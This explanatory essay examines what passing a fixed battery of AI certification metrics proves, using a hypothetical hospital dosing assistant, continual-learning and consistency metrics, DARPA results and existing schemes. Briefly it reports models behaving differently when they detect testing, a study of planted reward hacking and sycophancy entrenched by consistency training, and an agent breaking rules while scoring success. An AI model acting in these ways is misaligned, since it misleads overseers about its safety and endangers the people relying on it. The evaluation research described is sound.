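# Certifying AI systems as safe with a fixed battery of metrics: what a pass can and cannot guarantee

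## What a certificate claims and how a test battery supports it

In certification, a body assesses something against stated criteria and, if the criteria are met, confirms this in writing for others to rely on. Household appliances, aircraft software and factory quality systems all go through it. Certification of artificial intelligence is newer, but *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) already listed planned or running programmes from the European Commission, the engineering association IEEE and the government of Malta, among others.

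Some proposals would certify an AI system based solely on whether it reaches a required score on each test in a fixed set (a battery). Most people who rely on the certificate never saw the tests, and they care about the scores only as a sign of whether the system will behave safely when they use it.

A hospital might want to buy an AI assistant that answers nurses' and doctors' typed questions about medicines, such as how much of an antibiotic to give a patient of a certain weight, and drafts discharge letters. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The vendor has added written instructions, a search tool for the hospital's drug guide and access to patient records. The vendor offers a certificate, and the hospital's chief pharmacist has to decide how much to rely on it.

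### Certification, standards, regulations and audits

Cihon and colleagues define certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. An attestation is a formal statement, and whoever writes the criteria can make them lax or strict.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines its title term as any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and it classifies assessments by who does them. If the vendor tests its own assistant, that is first-party assessment. If the hospital runs a trial before buying, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A laboratory that neither supplies the assistant nor plans to use it does third-party assessment. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for a third party's attestation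 and call a vendor's statement about its own product a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry in the glossary of a European data-sharing project, repeats the ISO/IEC definition of certification. Everyday usage is looser, so the pharmacist should check who signed a certificate. Cihon and colleagues also count self-certification as certification, though they warn that it creates a conflict of interest.

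The assurance an attestation gives does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, according to a note in the ISO/IEC definition of attestation, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces. This limit applies even when a third party signs the attestation.

A standard is a document that contains criteria. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. A law may make a certificate a condition of sale. Cihon and colleagues cite the CE mark, which is mandatory for various products sold in the European Union. Where no such law exists, a vendor that ignores both the standard and the certificate risks only losing customers.

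Some standards cannot support a certificate. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a fact sheet on ISO's guidance for sustainable procurement, explains that an assessor needs specific provisions in clear, auditable wording, and a guidance standard contains only recommendations. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a vendor had followed the recommendation "Take reasonable care that the assistant gives sound advice," but they could hardly disagree about whether it had met the requirement "Answer at least 99% of these 1,000 dosing questions correctly." Much of the appeal of numerical thresholds comes from how little room they leave for such disagreement.

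An audit is an activity, whereas a certificate is a document. ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils the requirements. The hospital could commission an audit of its assistant, receive a forty-page report of its faults and never seek a certificate. A certifier may rely on an audit, tests or both.

### Four things a certificate can be about

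In AI, "certified" can describe a model, an application, a management process or a person, and a sales brochure may not make clear which.

A certificate for a model covers only the trained program, as its developer releases it. For the hospital, that means the language model before the vendor added the drug guide and the patient records. One certificate could serve every vendor that builds on the same model, but it leaves out most of what turns the model into a hospital assistant. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer could not practically list every risk its model carries in every field of use, and they give health care as an example.

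A certificate for a deployed application covers the whole product in a stated use, which means a particular model with particular instructions and access to records, answering a particular group of staff. If the instructions change, it counts as a different application for testing purposes.

A certificate for a management process concerns how the vendor runs its organisation, including whether it assigns responsibility, reviews risks, keeps records and corrects faults. ISO and IEC publish a standard of this kind for AI, and ISO (2025) has added requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. Buyers can easily misread such a certificate. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by IAF and ISO, stresses that ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management, sets requirements for a firm's quality system and not for its products, so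 the certificate does not imply that the product is certified. A vendor with excellent procedures can still sell an assistant that gets doses wrong, though it would probably discover the problem sooner and fix it.

A certificate can also attest to a person's training or skill, as when an engineer passes an examination or a nurse finishes a course on using the assistant.

These certificates can complement one another. Adel and colleagues recommend certifying an AI system against management standards or criteria of trustworthiness, by testing its AI components, or by some combination of these. A test battery, however, gives evidence only about the model or the application. Suppose the hospital's certificate is for the application.

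### Benchmarks, metrics, thresholds and claims

A benchmark is a set of test items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Each attempt at an item is a trial, a term from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The battery is the fixed set of tests that a system must take to get the certificate, and it may contain one benchmark or dozens.

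A metric is a number computed from the results, such as the share of answers that are correct. The pass threshold is the value that the metric must reach or, for a metric that counts errors, stay below. The certification scheme is the set of rules for what the assessor examines, who may assess, which criteria apply, and how long the certificate lasts.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) suggest thresholds for an aviation neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. They set separate limits on its overall rates of false alarms and missed aircraft, then add limits for particular weather, lighting and distances, because they think no single statistic gives a complete picture. A battery for the hospital assistant could follow the same pattern, with one threshold for all dosing questions and a stricter one for children's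 doses. Other metrics compare scores and can show whether the assistant loses an old skill after learning something new (forgetting), whether learning one task helps or harms its performance on another (transfer), and how often it behaves the same way across repeated trials or reworded questions (consistency).

An assurance claim is a statement about how a system will behave in use, offered with evidence so that others can rely on it. "Ward staff can safely use the assistant's dosing answers" is an assurance claim, while "On 3 March, version 2.1 of the assistant answered 993 of the 1,000 dosing questions correctly" is a record of an event. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that claims about results already obtained are true, and "validation" for confirming that claims about an intended future use are plausible. A certifier who reports a pass has verified the test result, but the pharmacist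 needs validation of the claim about future use.

### Why regulators and buyers want a fixed battery

The vendor knows far more about its assistant than the hospital does. Cihon and colleagues describe two problems this kind of imbalance causes. It is hard to pick a good supplier, and hard to check afterwards that the supplier keeps to what it agreed. They note that outsiders can see some qualities, including safety against rare threats, only over many observations. One ward might wait months to meet an error that turns up once in ten thousand answers, but a laboratory with an automated battery can put ten thousand questions to the assistant before the hospital buys it. Certification can also change what vendors do, since those that have invested in safety get credit for it and the others risk exposure.

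A fixed battery has practical advantages over other forms of assessment that could serve the same ends. If three vendors take the same tests under the same scoring rules, the hospital can compare their results directly, which it could not do with three consultants' reports. A second laboratory can rerun the tests to check the first. The battery is also cheap to run because software grades the answers, often using another language model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

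A fixed battery also leaves less room for dispute about the decision. When the scheme sets the threshold before anyone sees a score, neither side can change it to suit the result. A regulator who refuses a certificate because a system scored 98.2% against a threshold of 99% can cite the score, rather than having to defend the judgment of an expert panel. The fixed threshold also protects the vendor from an arbitrary refusal.

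Automated grading is convenient, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that it can push evaluators to design tests around whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they set out to measure. For example, a machine can grade a multiple-choice question about a drug interaction much more easily than it can judge whether a discharge letter would mislead a tired family doctor.

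### Five steps from "it passed" to "it is safe in use"

To get from the record of a pass to the claim that the assistant is safe on the wards, the pharmacist has to accept five further statements:

1. The score reflects the true rate at which the system succeeds on tests of this kind.
2. The tests measure the property they are named after.
3. The behaviour carries over from the tests to real conditions.
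4. The system in use is still the one the assessor tested.
5. The failure rate that the threshold allows is acceptable, given the harm a failure can do and the volume of use.

The assistant got 993 of 1,000 dosing questions right, but on a different thousand from the same source it might have got 985, which is below the threshold. In its work on the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. A safety claim depends on generalised accuracy, which the score only estimates. Adel and colleagues give the general rule that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. Leaked questions can also make a score misleading, because a model that met the test items in training may do better on them than on fresh ones. A false pass occurs when chance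 or leakage lifts a system's score above the threshold although its generalised accuracy is below it.

**The property.** A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. Suppose a "medication safety" benchmark consists of questions from a pharmacology exam. An assistant could pass by knowing every textbook dose, yet fail to notice kidney disease in a patient's record that makes the dose dangerous. That assistant has met the requirement, so the result is not a false pass, but the requirement itself is inadequate. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling, where a scheme enforces its criteria properly but the criteria do not bring about what its designers wanted.

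**Real conditions.** Test questions tend to be complete and well spelled, while a nurse on a night shift may type half a sentence with abbreviations and leave out the patient's weight. This difference between test inputs and real inputs is called distribution shift. Gariel and colleagues make it an explicit goal of their framework that test results carry over to real use: "Acceptable performance on the certification dataset implies performance in the operational domain." To support this, they ask the applicant to list every external condition the system may meet, with its expected frequency, and to test on data that cover those conditions and were not used in training. Wards also change, so test data that once matched real inputs may stop matching them. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) therefore treats monitoring after deployment as a required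 activity. Some language models can also pick up cues that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

A certificate assumes that the system in use is the same one that was tested. In June the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and the hospital rewrites the instructions to make answers shorter, but the certificate still refers to version 2.1. Gariel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model stays fixed. They exclude systems that keep learning in flight, because those would make decisions with an unverified model. A hospital that rents its assistant over the internet may not be able to keep the model fixed, and the company that runs it can change its configuration in ways that are difficult to detect from overall scores. The usual remedy is recertification, which means assessing the system again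 after a change or after a set time.

**The acceptable rate.** A threshold of 99% permits one wrong answer in a hundred. Suppose a hospital's wards ask 2,000 dosing questions a day. (The figures in this example are invented, and a real hospital would have to find its own.) An assistant that only just meets the threshold gives 20 wrong answers a day, or 7,300 a year. If one in fifty of those would injure a patient when followed, that makes 146 dangerous answers, and if nurses catch nine in ten of them, about 15 injuries a year remain. The same threshold would be acceptable for an assistant that drafts the canteen menu. Santhanam and colleagues say that a task is unsuitable for AI when its consequences are grave and confidence in the output is low, and ideal when its consequences are slight and confidence is high. Most hospital uses fall somewhere in between, and someone has to decide what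 error rate is tolerable for them, because no test result can settle it.

The steps depend on one another, so doubts about them accumulate. Suppose the pharmacist is 90% confident of each of the first four, taking the earlier ones as given. Her confidence in all four together is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. This is her confidence in the argument from the score to the claim, and the assistant may still be safe for reasons the battery didn't test. Ten thousand more test questions might raise her confidence in the score from 90% to 99%, but her confidence in all four steps would rise only to about 72%. To raise it much further, she would need evidence about the other steps. Engineers call a written argument that supplies this evidence a safety case.

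## Measuring forgetting, transfer and consistency against pass thresholds

The hospital's assistant will keep changing after purchase because the vendor will want to teach it new tasks. This extra training can make a model worse at tasks it already does well. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, have metrics for that damage and for how much learning one task helps with another. A certification scheme could set a pass threshold for each. Metrics for consistency come mostly from work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. All of these metrics are easy to compute, but it is harder to say what a pass shows about a system.

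### The score matrix

Suppose the vendor trains the assistant in three stages. Stage 1 teaches it to refuse requests for unsafe dosage advice (task A), stage 2 teaches triage, or sorting patients by urgency (task B), and stage 3 teaches billing (task C). After every stage, a laboratory tests the assistant on all three tasks, including those not yet taught. It records the scores in a matrix R with one row per stage and one column per task, so R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i. The figures here are invented.

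| | A: refusing unsafe dosage advice | B: triage | C: billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | – | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| After stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After stage 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| After stage 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced this matrix and two formulas for transfer. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task, from the end of its own training to the end of the last stage. With T tasks:

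*Backward transfer = [sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i), for i from 1 to T − 1] ÷ (T − 1)*

The assistant's score on task A fell from 0.98 to 0.83, and its score on task B rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Backward transfer is therefore (−0.15 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = −0.06.

Forward transfer measures the head start that earlier training gives on a task the vendor has not yet taught. It compares the score just before the task's own training with b(i), the score of an untrained model:

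*Forward transfer = [sum of R(i − 1, i) − b(i), for i from 2 to T] ÷ (T − 1)*

Triage scored 0.60 before its own stage, against a baseline of 0.50, and billing scored 0.55 before its own stage, against a baseline of 0.35. The average gain over baseline is (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15.

For forgetting, *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) takes the best score the system had on a task at any earlier stage and subtracts its current score. The average over the earlier tasks is:

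*Average forgetting = [sum of (best earlier score on task j) − R(T, j), for j from 1 to T − 1] ÷ (T − 1)*

The assistant's average forgetting is (0.15 − 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.06. This equals its backward transfer with the sign reversed, because its best score on each of A and B before the last stage came right after that task's own stage.

Now suppose the scheme allows average forgetting of up to 0.08 and requires forward transfer of at least 0. The assistant passes both, yet its error rate on task A has risen from 2% to 17%, so out of 1,000 requests for unsafe dosage advice, it now complies with 170 instead of 20. The formula doesn't show this because the gain in triage offsets the loss in refusals. Mean accuracy over the three tasks would look even better, since it rose from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90 while the refusals got worse.

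The problem grows with the number of tasks in the battery. Under a limit of 0.08 on average forgetting, one task can fall by 16 points if there are two earlier tasks, or by 80 points if there are ten, as long as the others hold steady. A vendor could make the limit easier to meet by adding tasks on which performance is unlikely to drop.

A separate limit for each task would have caught the fault, since forgetting on task A alone is 0.15. A minimum score, such as 0.97 on task A after every stage, would also have caught it. Gariel and colleagues similarly added limits for particular weather and lighting conditions to the overall limits for their aviation network.

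### One matrix, several answers

These metrics can be computed in more than one way. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting so that any improvement counts as zero, which prevents gains on one task from cancelling losses on another. On the hospital's matrix, this gives 0.075. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages the changes after every stage, not only the last, which gives a loss of 0.05. With a limit of 0.07, the assistant would fail under the survey's definition and pass under the other two with no change in its behaviour, so a scheme has to publish the formula along with the threshold.

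Definitions of forward transfer vary even more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure the score on a task before any training on it. Pan and colleagues describe a different version as standard in continual reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards by trial and error. That version measures how quickly a system learns a task during training, compared with one that learns the task alone, and they warn against confusing the two. Both versions are mainly useful to the vendor, for judging how easily it can add a new skill. It is hard to see why a pharmacist should count a head start in learning billing as evidence of safety.

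A system can also score well on forgetting but perform poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several systems on 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated to a different angle. One system used a separate small network for every task, so later training could not disturb earlier tasks. Its backward transfer was zero, but its average accuracy was only 56%, compared with 86% for their own method. A system that never learns anything new also has nothing to forget, so *Riemannian Walk* pairs forgetting with a measure of "intransigence", the inability to learn new tasks.

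Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested preferring the model with higher transfer when two models have similar accuracy; they did not propose their transfer metrics as stand-alone tests. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) argues that average forgetting does not fairly represent how a model responds, because the problem gets harder as tasks accumulate. Some of the fall in a score may therefore come from the harder problem rather than from lost knowledge. The cause makes no difference to a patient who gets a wrong answer, which is another reason to test the score itself as well as the change in it.

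### DARPA's thresholds for lifelong learning

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported a large trial of such metrics with thresholds through its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests and how five research groups used them.

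They set three conditions for a lifelong learner. Continuous learning requires the system to keep improving on a changing stream of new and recurring tasks, despite noise and irrelevant information. Transfer and adaptation requires it to do better on average at the next task as it gains experience, and to maintain its performance when the current task changes rapidly. Scalability requires it to keep learning for an arbitrarily long time with limited memory and computing time.

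Five metrics cover these conditions. Two of them use a single-task expert, a comparison system that learns only the one task.

| Metric | Condition | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Continuous learning | Later scores on a task, minus the score after its most recent training | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Transfer and adaptation | Score on a task not yet taught, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
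| Backward transfer | Transfer and adaptation | Score on a known task after learning a new one, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Scalability | Performance over all training on a task, divided by the single-task expert's | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | Scalability | Peak performance and the experience needed to reach it, relative to the single-task expert | 1 |

A value above the threshold counted as demonstrating lifelong learning. A value below it meant that the system was forgetting, that one task was interfering with another, or that the system was doing worse than the single-task expert.

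Each test run, which the programme called a lifetime, alternated blocks of learning with blocks of evaluation. During evaluation the researchers froze the system so it could not learn from the test. In "condensed" scenarios each task got a single long learning block, while "dispersed" scenarios spread the same experience over several shorter blocks in shuffled order. The order of tasks also varied between lifetimes. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes per system and say even this is probably too few. They tested statistically whether each metric's average was significantly above its threshold.

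All five groups worked in simulators. The table gives average results for one version of each group's system.

| Group and setting | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: household robot looking for objects | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: drone identifying vehicles and traffic equipment | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
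| HRL Laboratories: car and motorcycle in traffic | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: exploring a 3D world | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: the strategy game StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The groups tested 18 configurations in total. Thirteen met the threshold for forward transfer, but only three met the one for performance maintenance. Overall, a little over half of the results met their thresholds (the paper gives two totals, 52 of 90 in the text and 45 of 85 under the table). By the paper's significance tests, only Teledyne's full system and one of Argonne's configurations met all five thresholds.

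Argonne ran the same learning algorithm in two simulated worlds. One was L2Explorer, a first-person 3D environment that testers can reconfigure for each task (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, *L2Explorer*). The other, Roundworld, had the same tasks with simpler objects and images. The algorithm cleared all five thresholds in Roundworld, but in L2Explorer it was significantly above only the two for transfer. An assessor who tested it only in Roundworld would have passed it.

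Improving one metric often made another worse. Pennsylvania's early robot forgot badly, with a performance maintenance of −60.1. A new method raised this to −14.0 and further tuning raised it to 4.4, but the tuning also cut sample efficiency from 1.88 to 0.83. Teledyne found that a component for consolidating memories raised forward transfer but lowered performance maintenance. HRL weakened the mechanism that protected old knowledge because it expected the mechanism to lock in half-learned skills. Three metrics improved and two fell, with sample efficiency dropping by about half. The weakened version's averages were above all five thresholds, but its performance maintenance averaged only 0.26 with a standard deviation of 3.84 between lifetimes, so passing that threshold could easily have been chance.

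The hospital assistant would fail DARPA's thresholds, which allow no net loss and so are stricter than the 0.08 limit. Its matrix gives a performance maintenance of −0.03 and a backward transfer, averaged over the three pairs of tasks, of 0.96. But both metrics are averages, so a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. If triage had scored only 0.80 after stage 2 and still reached 0.95 at the end, the assistant would have passed both metrics with refusals just as bad.

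Baker and colleagues set these thresholds to define lifelong learning, not safety. They chose perfect memory and perfect transfer, admitted that this could over-penalise a system, and said their aim was to understand systems' strengths and weaknesses, not to find the best one. Performance maintenance measures only changes in performance, so a simulated car that crashed on a third of its trips when it first learned to drive, and still did so at the end, could meet the threshold of zero. Baker and colleagues recommend adding a simple performance threshold, specific to each environment, to check that the system has learned the task.

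Anyone adapting these research metrics for safety certification would therefore need a new argument for every threshold. It is unclear whether any certification body already runs a safety scheme based on exactly forgetting, transfer and consistency.

### Passing every metric or reaching a total score

A certification scheme that uses several metrics needs a rule for combining the results. It can require a pass on every metric (a conjunctive rule) or set one threshold for a weighted sum of the metrics.

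Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed ranking continual learners by a weighted average of seven criteria, each scored from 0 to 1: accuracy, remembering (the opposite of forgetting), improvement on old tasks, forward transfer, and efficiency in model size, stored training data and computation. They tried it on five training strategies that learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in small photographs, ten kinds at a time.

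The "naïve" strategy kept training with almost no protection against forgetting. It had the lowest accuracy (0.38) and the lowest score for remembering (0.67) of the five strategies. When the metrics were weighted equally, it still came second with 0.514, because it stored no old data and used less computation. That put it just ahead of the "cumulative" strategy (0.513), which retrained on all the old data every time and had an accuracy of 0.72 and a perfect score for remembering. The naïve strategy came last under two other sets of weights, both of which gave accuracy 40% of the total.

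So the ranking depended on the weights, which reflect a judgment about what matters. That may be fine for choosing a training method, because a developer can trade memory use for accuracy. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the score optional and say it is most meaningful where a community agrees on the criteria. In a hospital, using less data storage does not make up for giving a patient the wrong dose. A conjunctive rule, which requires every metric to meet its own threshold, prevents that kind of trade. For example, a minimum of 0.9 for remembering would have excluded the naïve strategy whatever the weights.

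Under the conjunctive rule, a scheme with many tests will also reject some sound systems. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only about 60%. Vendors will press for lower thresholds as a result. The extra tests are still worthwhile if they measure different things. Baker and colleagues expected some pairs of their metrics to be strongly correlated, but the strongest correlation they found was 0.45, so a pass on one metric was a poor substitute for testing another.

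Requiring a system to pass every metric also does not fix a badly built metric. The hospital assistant met both of the scheme's limits. The requirement protects patients only if whatever could hurt them has its own threshold.

### Two meanings of consistency

Agreement across reworded questions and success across repeated trials need separate tests.

To measure agreement across paraphrases, a tester words each question several ways, calculates the share of answer pairs that match, and averages over the questions. If four wordings of a dosing question produce the same dose three times and a different dose once, three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 0.5. Scoring by the share of answers that match the most common answer would give 0.75. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) expresses the general idea as the expected distance between a model's outputs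 under two variations of the same input. The tester chooses the variations and the distance measure, and the formula does not include the correct answer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each trial succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p to the power k. At 95% per trial, the chance of eight successes out of eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If ward staff asked the assistant the same question on eight shifts, they would then have about a one in three chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

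That calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Yao and colleagues tested customer-service agents on customers simulated by a second language model. They counted a trial as a success if the shop's database ended in the right state and the customer had received the necessary information. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks, and in all eight trials of a task about 25% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only 2% (61% to the eighth power). It must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

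An average of 95% can therefore describe different assistants. One has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly each time, so its pass^8 is 66%. Another always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 95%. Asking again may expose an error by the first assistant but never by the second. If the questions the second assistant fails are about newborn babies, its higher consistency score does not make it safe to rely on for those questions.

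Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials, drawn from those run, that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the case of eight successes in ten trials, where only one of the 45 possible groups of eight is free of failures, so pass^8 is 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives about 17%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, sets out both calculations. The group method is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a single result from ten trials can be far off. Even success in every trial does not establish a true success rate of one, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

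Many developers never repeat their trials. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for often reporting only the single-trial success rate, and too often from one run. Even a few repetitions can reveal inconsistency. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, DeepSeek-V3 met the required standard on 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but met it in all three of three attempts on only 5%.

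When each trial gets a graded score, the tester must also decide what score counts as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) set the mark at 0.75 out of 1 and ranked models by how often they reached it in all three trials. Moving the mark to between 0.70 and 0.80 barely changed the ranking. At 0.90, agreement with the original ranking dropped to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The stability under small changes is reassuring, but a certificate depends on whether a system reaches the mark, not on its rank.

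### Consistently wrong

An assistant that gives the adult dose for every child, however the nurse words the question, scores a perfect 1 for agreement across paraphrases. Pass^k is safer because it counts correct answers, but it still misses any error that the scoring misses. Yao and colleagues note that their agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still score a success. The agent could therefore pass eight out of eight trials while breaking the same rule each time.

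If a certificate rewards consistency, vendors have a reason to train for it. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what such training does to a model that already has a fault. They trained faults into seven openly available language models, producing 108 faulty models. Some had learned reward hacking, exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without doing it. Some showed emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Others relied on misleading patterns in their data, or were sycophantic and agreed with users who were wrong.

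The researchers then applied seven consistency training methods and compared the rate of bad behaviour before and after, over 602 total runs. In some methods, the model produced or selected its own training answers, for example by keeping those that stayed the same across different answer formats. Others trained the model to respond to a leading question as it would to a neutral one.

The outcome depended on the fault. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Reliance on misleading patterns fell in half of the runs, as chance would produce, and sycophancy fell in only 25%. One method, which made the model's internal activity match between leading and neutral questions, reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. But it raised sycophancy by an average of 19 points.

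Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy because sycophancy is the more stable fault. Reward hacking took many forms, and its outputs differed about ten times as much between a small and a large model as sycophantic outputs did. Sycophancy followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, which the training could reinforce. They do not claim that this is a complete causal account. Training the model on its own answers without selecting among them also reduced reward hacking but did not increase sycophancy, so the selection step may be partly responsible for the increase.

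The sycophancy test used arithmetic. The user proposed a wrong answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether it was right. A similar failure on a hospital ward would be a nurse typing the wrong dose, "I think it's 400 mg, is that right?", and the assistant saying yes. Consistency training might make the assistant say yes more reliably.

The experiment does not show that consistency training makes ordinary models worse. The researchers deliberately introduced the faults into the models they tested, and other language models did much of the grading. In the Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base versions but hardly changed in the versions that had received instruction training with human feedback. Africa and Mani also point out that in earlier work, two of the same methods reinforced good behaviour in normal models because those models usually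 gave sound answers to neutral questions. Consistency training seems to strengthen whatever stable habits a model already has.

Beyond the planted faults, consistency training was also followed by more compliance with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Loss of safety is a known risk of further training in general, so consistency may not be the only cause. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before they train for consistency and to repeat their safety tests afterwards. A scheme with a consistency threshold could require tests of harmful behaviour on the version of the model that met the threshold.

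## What existing certification schemes test and what their certificates say

Certification bodies, governments and industry groups already assess AI systems. They test for harmful content, wrong answers and vulnerability to attack more than for forgetting or transfer, and some examine only documents and procedures. The table compares eight schemes that a buyer could encounter in late 2026.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Test battery | Threshold | Repetition | What a positive result states |
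|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | A public generative AI service, its training data and its safeguards | The standard sets the size and topics of the question banks, not the questions | At least 90% of outputs free of listed risks, plus limits on refusals | After important model updates; monthly updates to the question banks | The service complies with the standard |
| MLCommons AILuminate | A chatbot's single replies | Over 24,000 prompts, with no advance notice to the models | Five grades, mostly relative to a reference system | Each grade belongs to one benchmark version | A named system earned a named grade |
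| AIUC-1 | An AI agent as deployed, with its controls | Thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents | No pass rate announced | Tests at least quarterly; certificate lasts 12 months | The agent meets the AIUC-1 standard |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished application built on a language model | Measures such as correctness and toxicity | None reported | None reported | An evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses |
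| BSI risk management assessment | How a company controls the risks of one AI product | None | Two risk management frameworks | None reported | A certificate that refers to both frameworks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | None | The requirements of the standard | Periodic audits | The management system conforms |
| EU AI Act, third-party route for biometrics | Technical documents and quality management | No fixed battery | Legal requirements | The Act has rules on later changes | The documentation meets the Act |
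| Singapore's tester accreditation | A firm that tests AI systems | Guidelines covering five risks | Competence, good standing and sound finances | None reported | The firm is fit to do the testing |

Only the Chinese standard and AILuminate come with published numbers, and a buyer has to read the two sets of numbers differently.

### Pass rates and grades for chatbots

China has the clearest numerical threshold. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

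At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of 31 listed risks. Eight of the risks concern prohibited content, such as pornography and incitement to subversion, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include unfair competition, defamation and harm to someone's health. Services in sensitive fields such as medical information must also avoid answers that are grossly inaccurate or of no help to the user.

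An appendix included in the standard for reference explains how to measure this. The assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk of prohibited or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each other risk. Human graders mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Keyword filters or classification models mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn more or less independently. Both results must reach 90%.

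The appendix has separate limits for refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about Chinese history, culture and ethnicity. Each rate is measured on a sample of at least 300 questions. Without the 5% limit, a model that refused everything would do very well. The main text of the standard also requires refusals but gives no percentage.

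Training data must also meet thresholds. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample checked by people must be clean.

The 90% threshold applies to an average, which can hide failures on a particular risk. Suppose the vendor offered its medicines assistant to the Chinese public. A question bank of the minimum size might include only 20 questions about endangering someone's health, or 1% of the total, so an assistant that failed all 20 could still score 99%. The assessor also writes the questions around the 31 risks, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things. The failure rate in daily use could therefore be far below 10%, but nobody can work it out from the test result.

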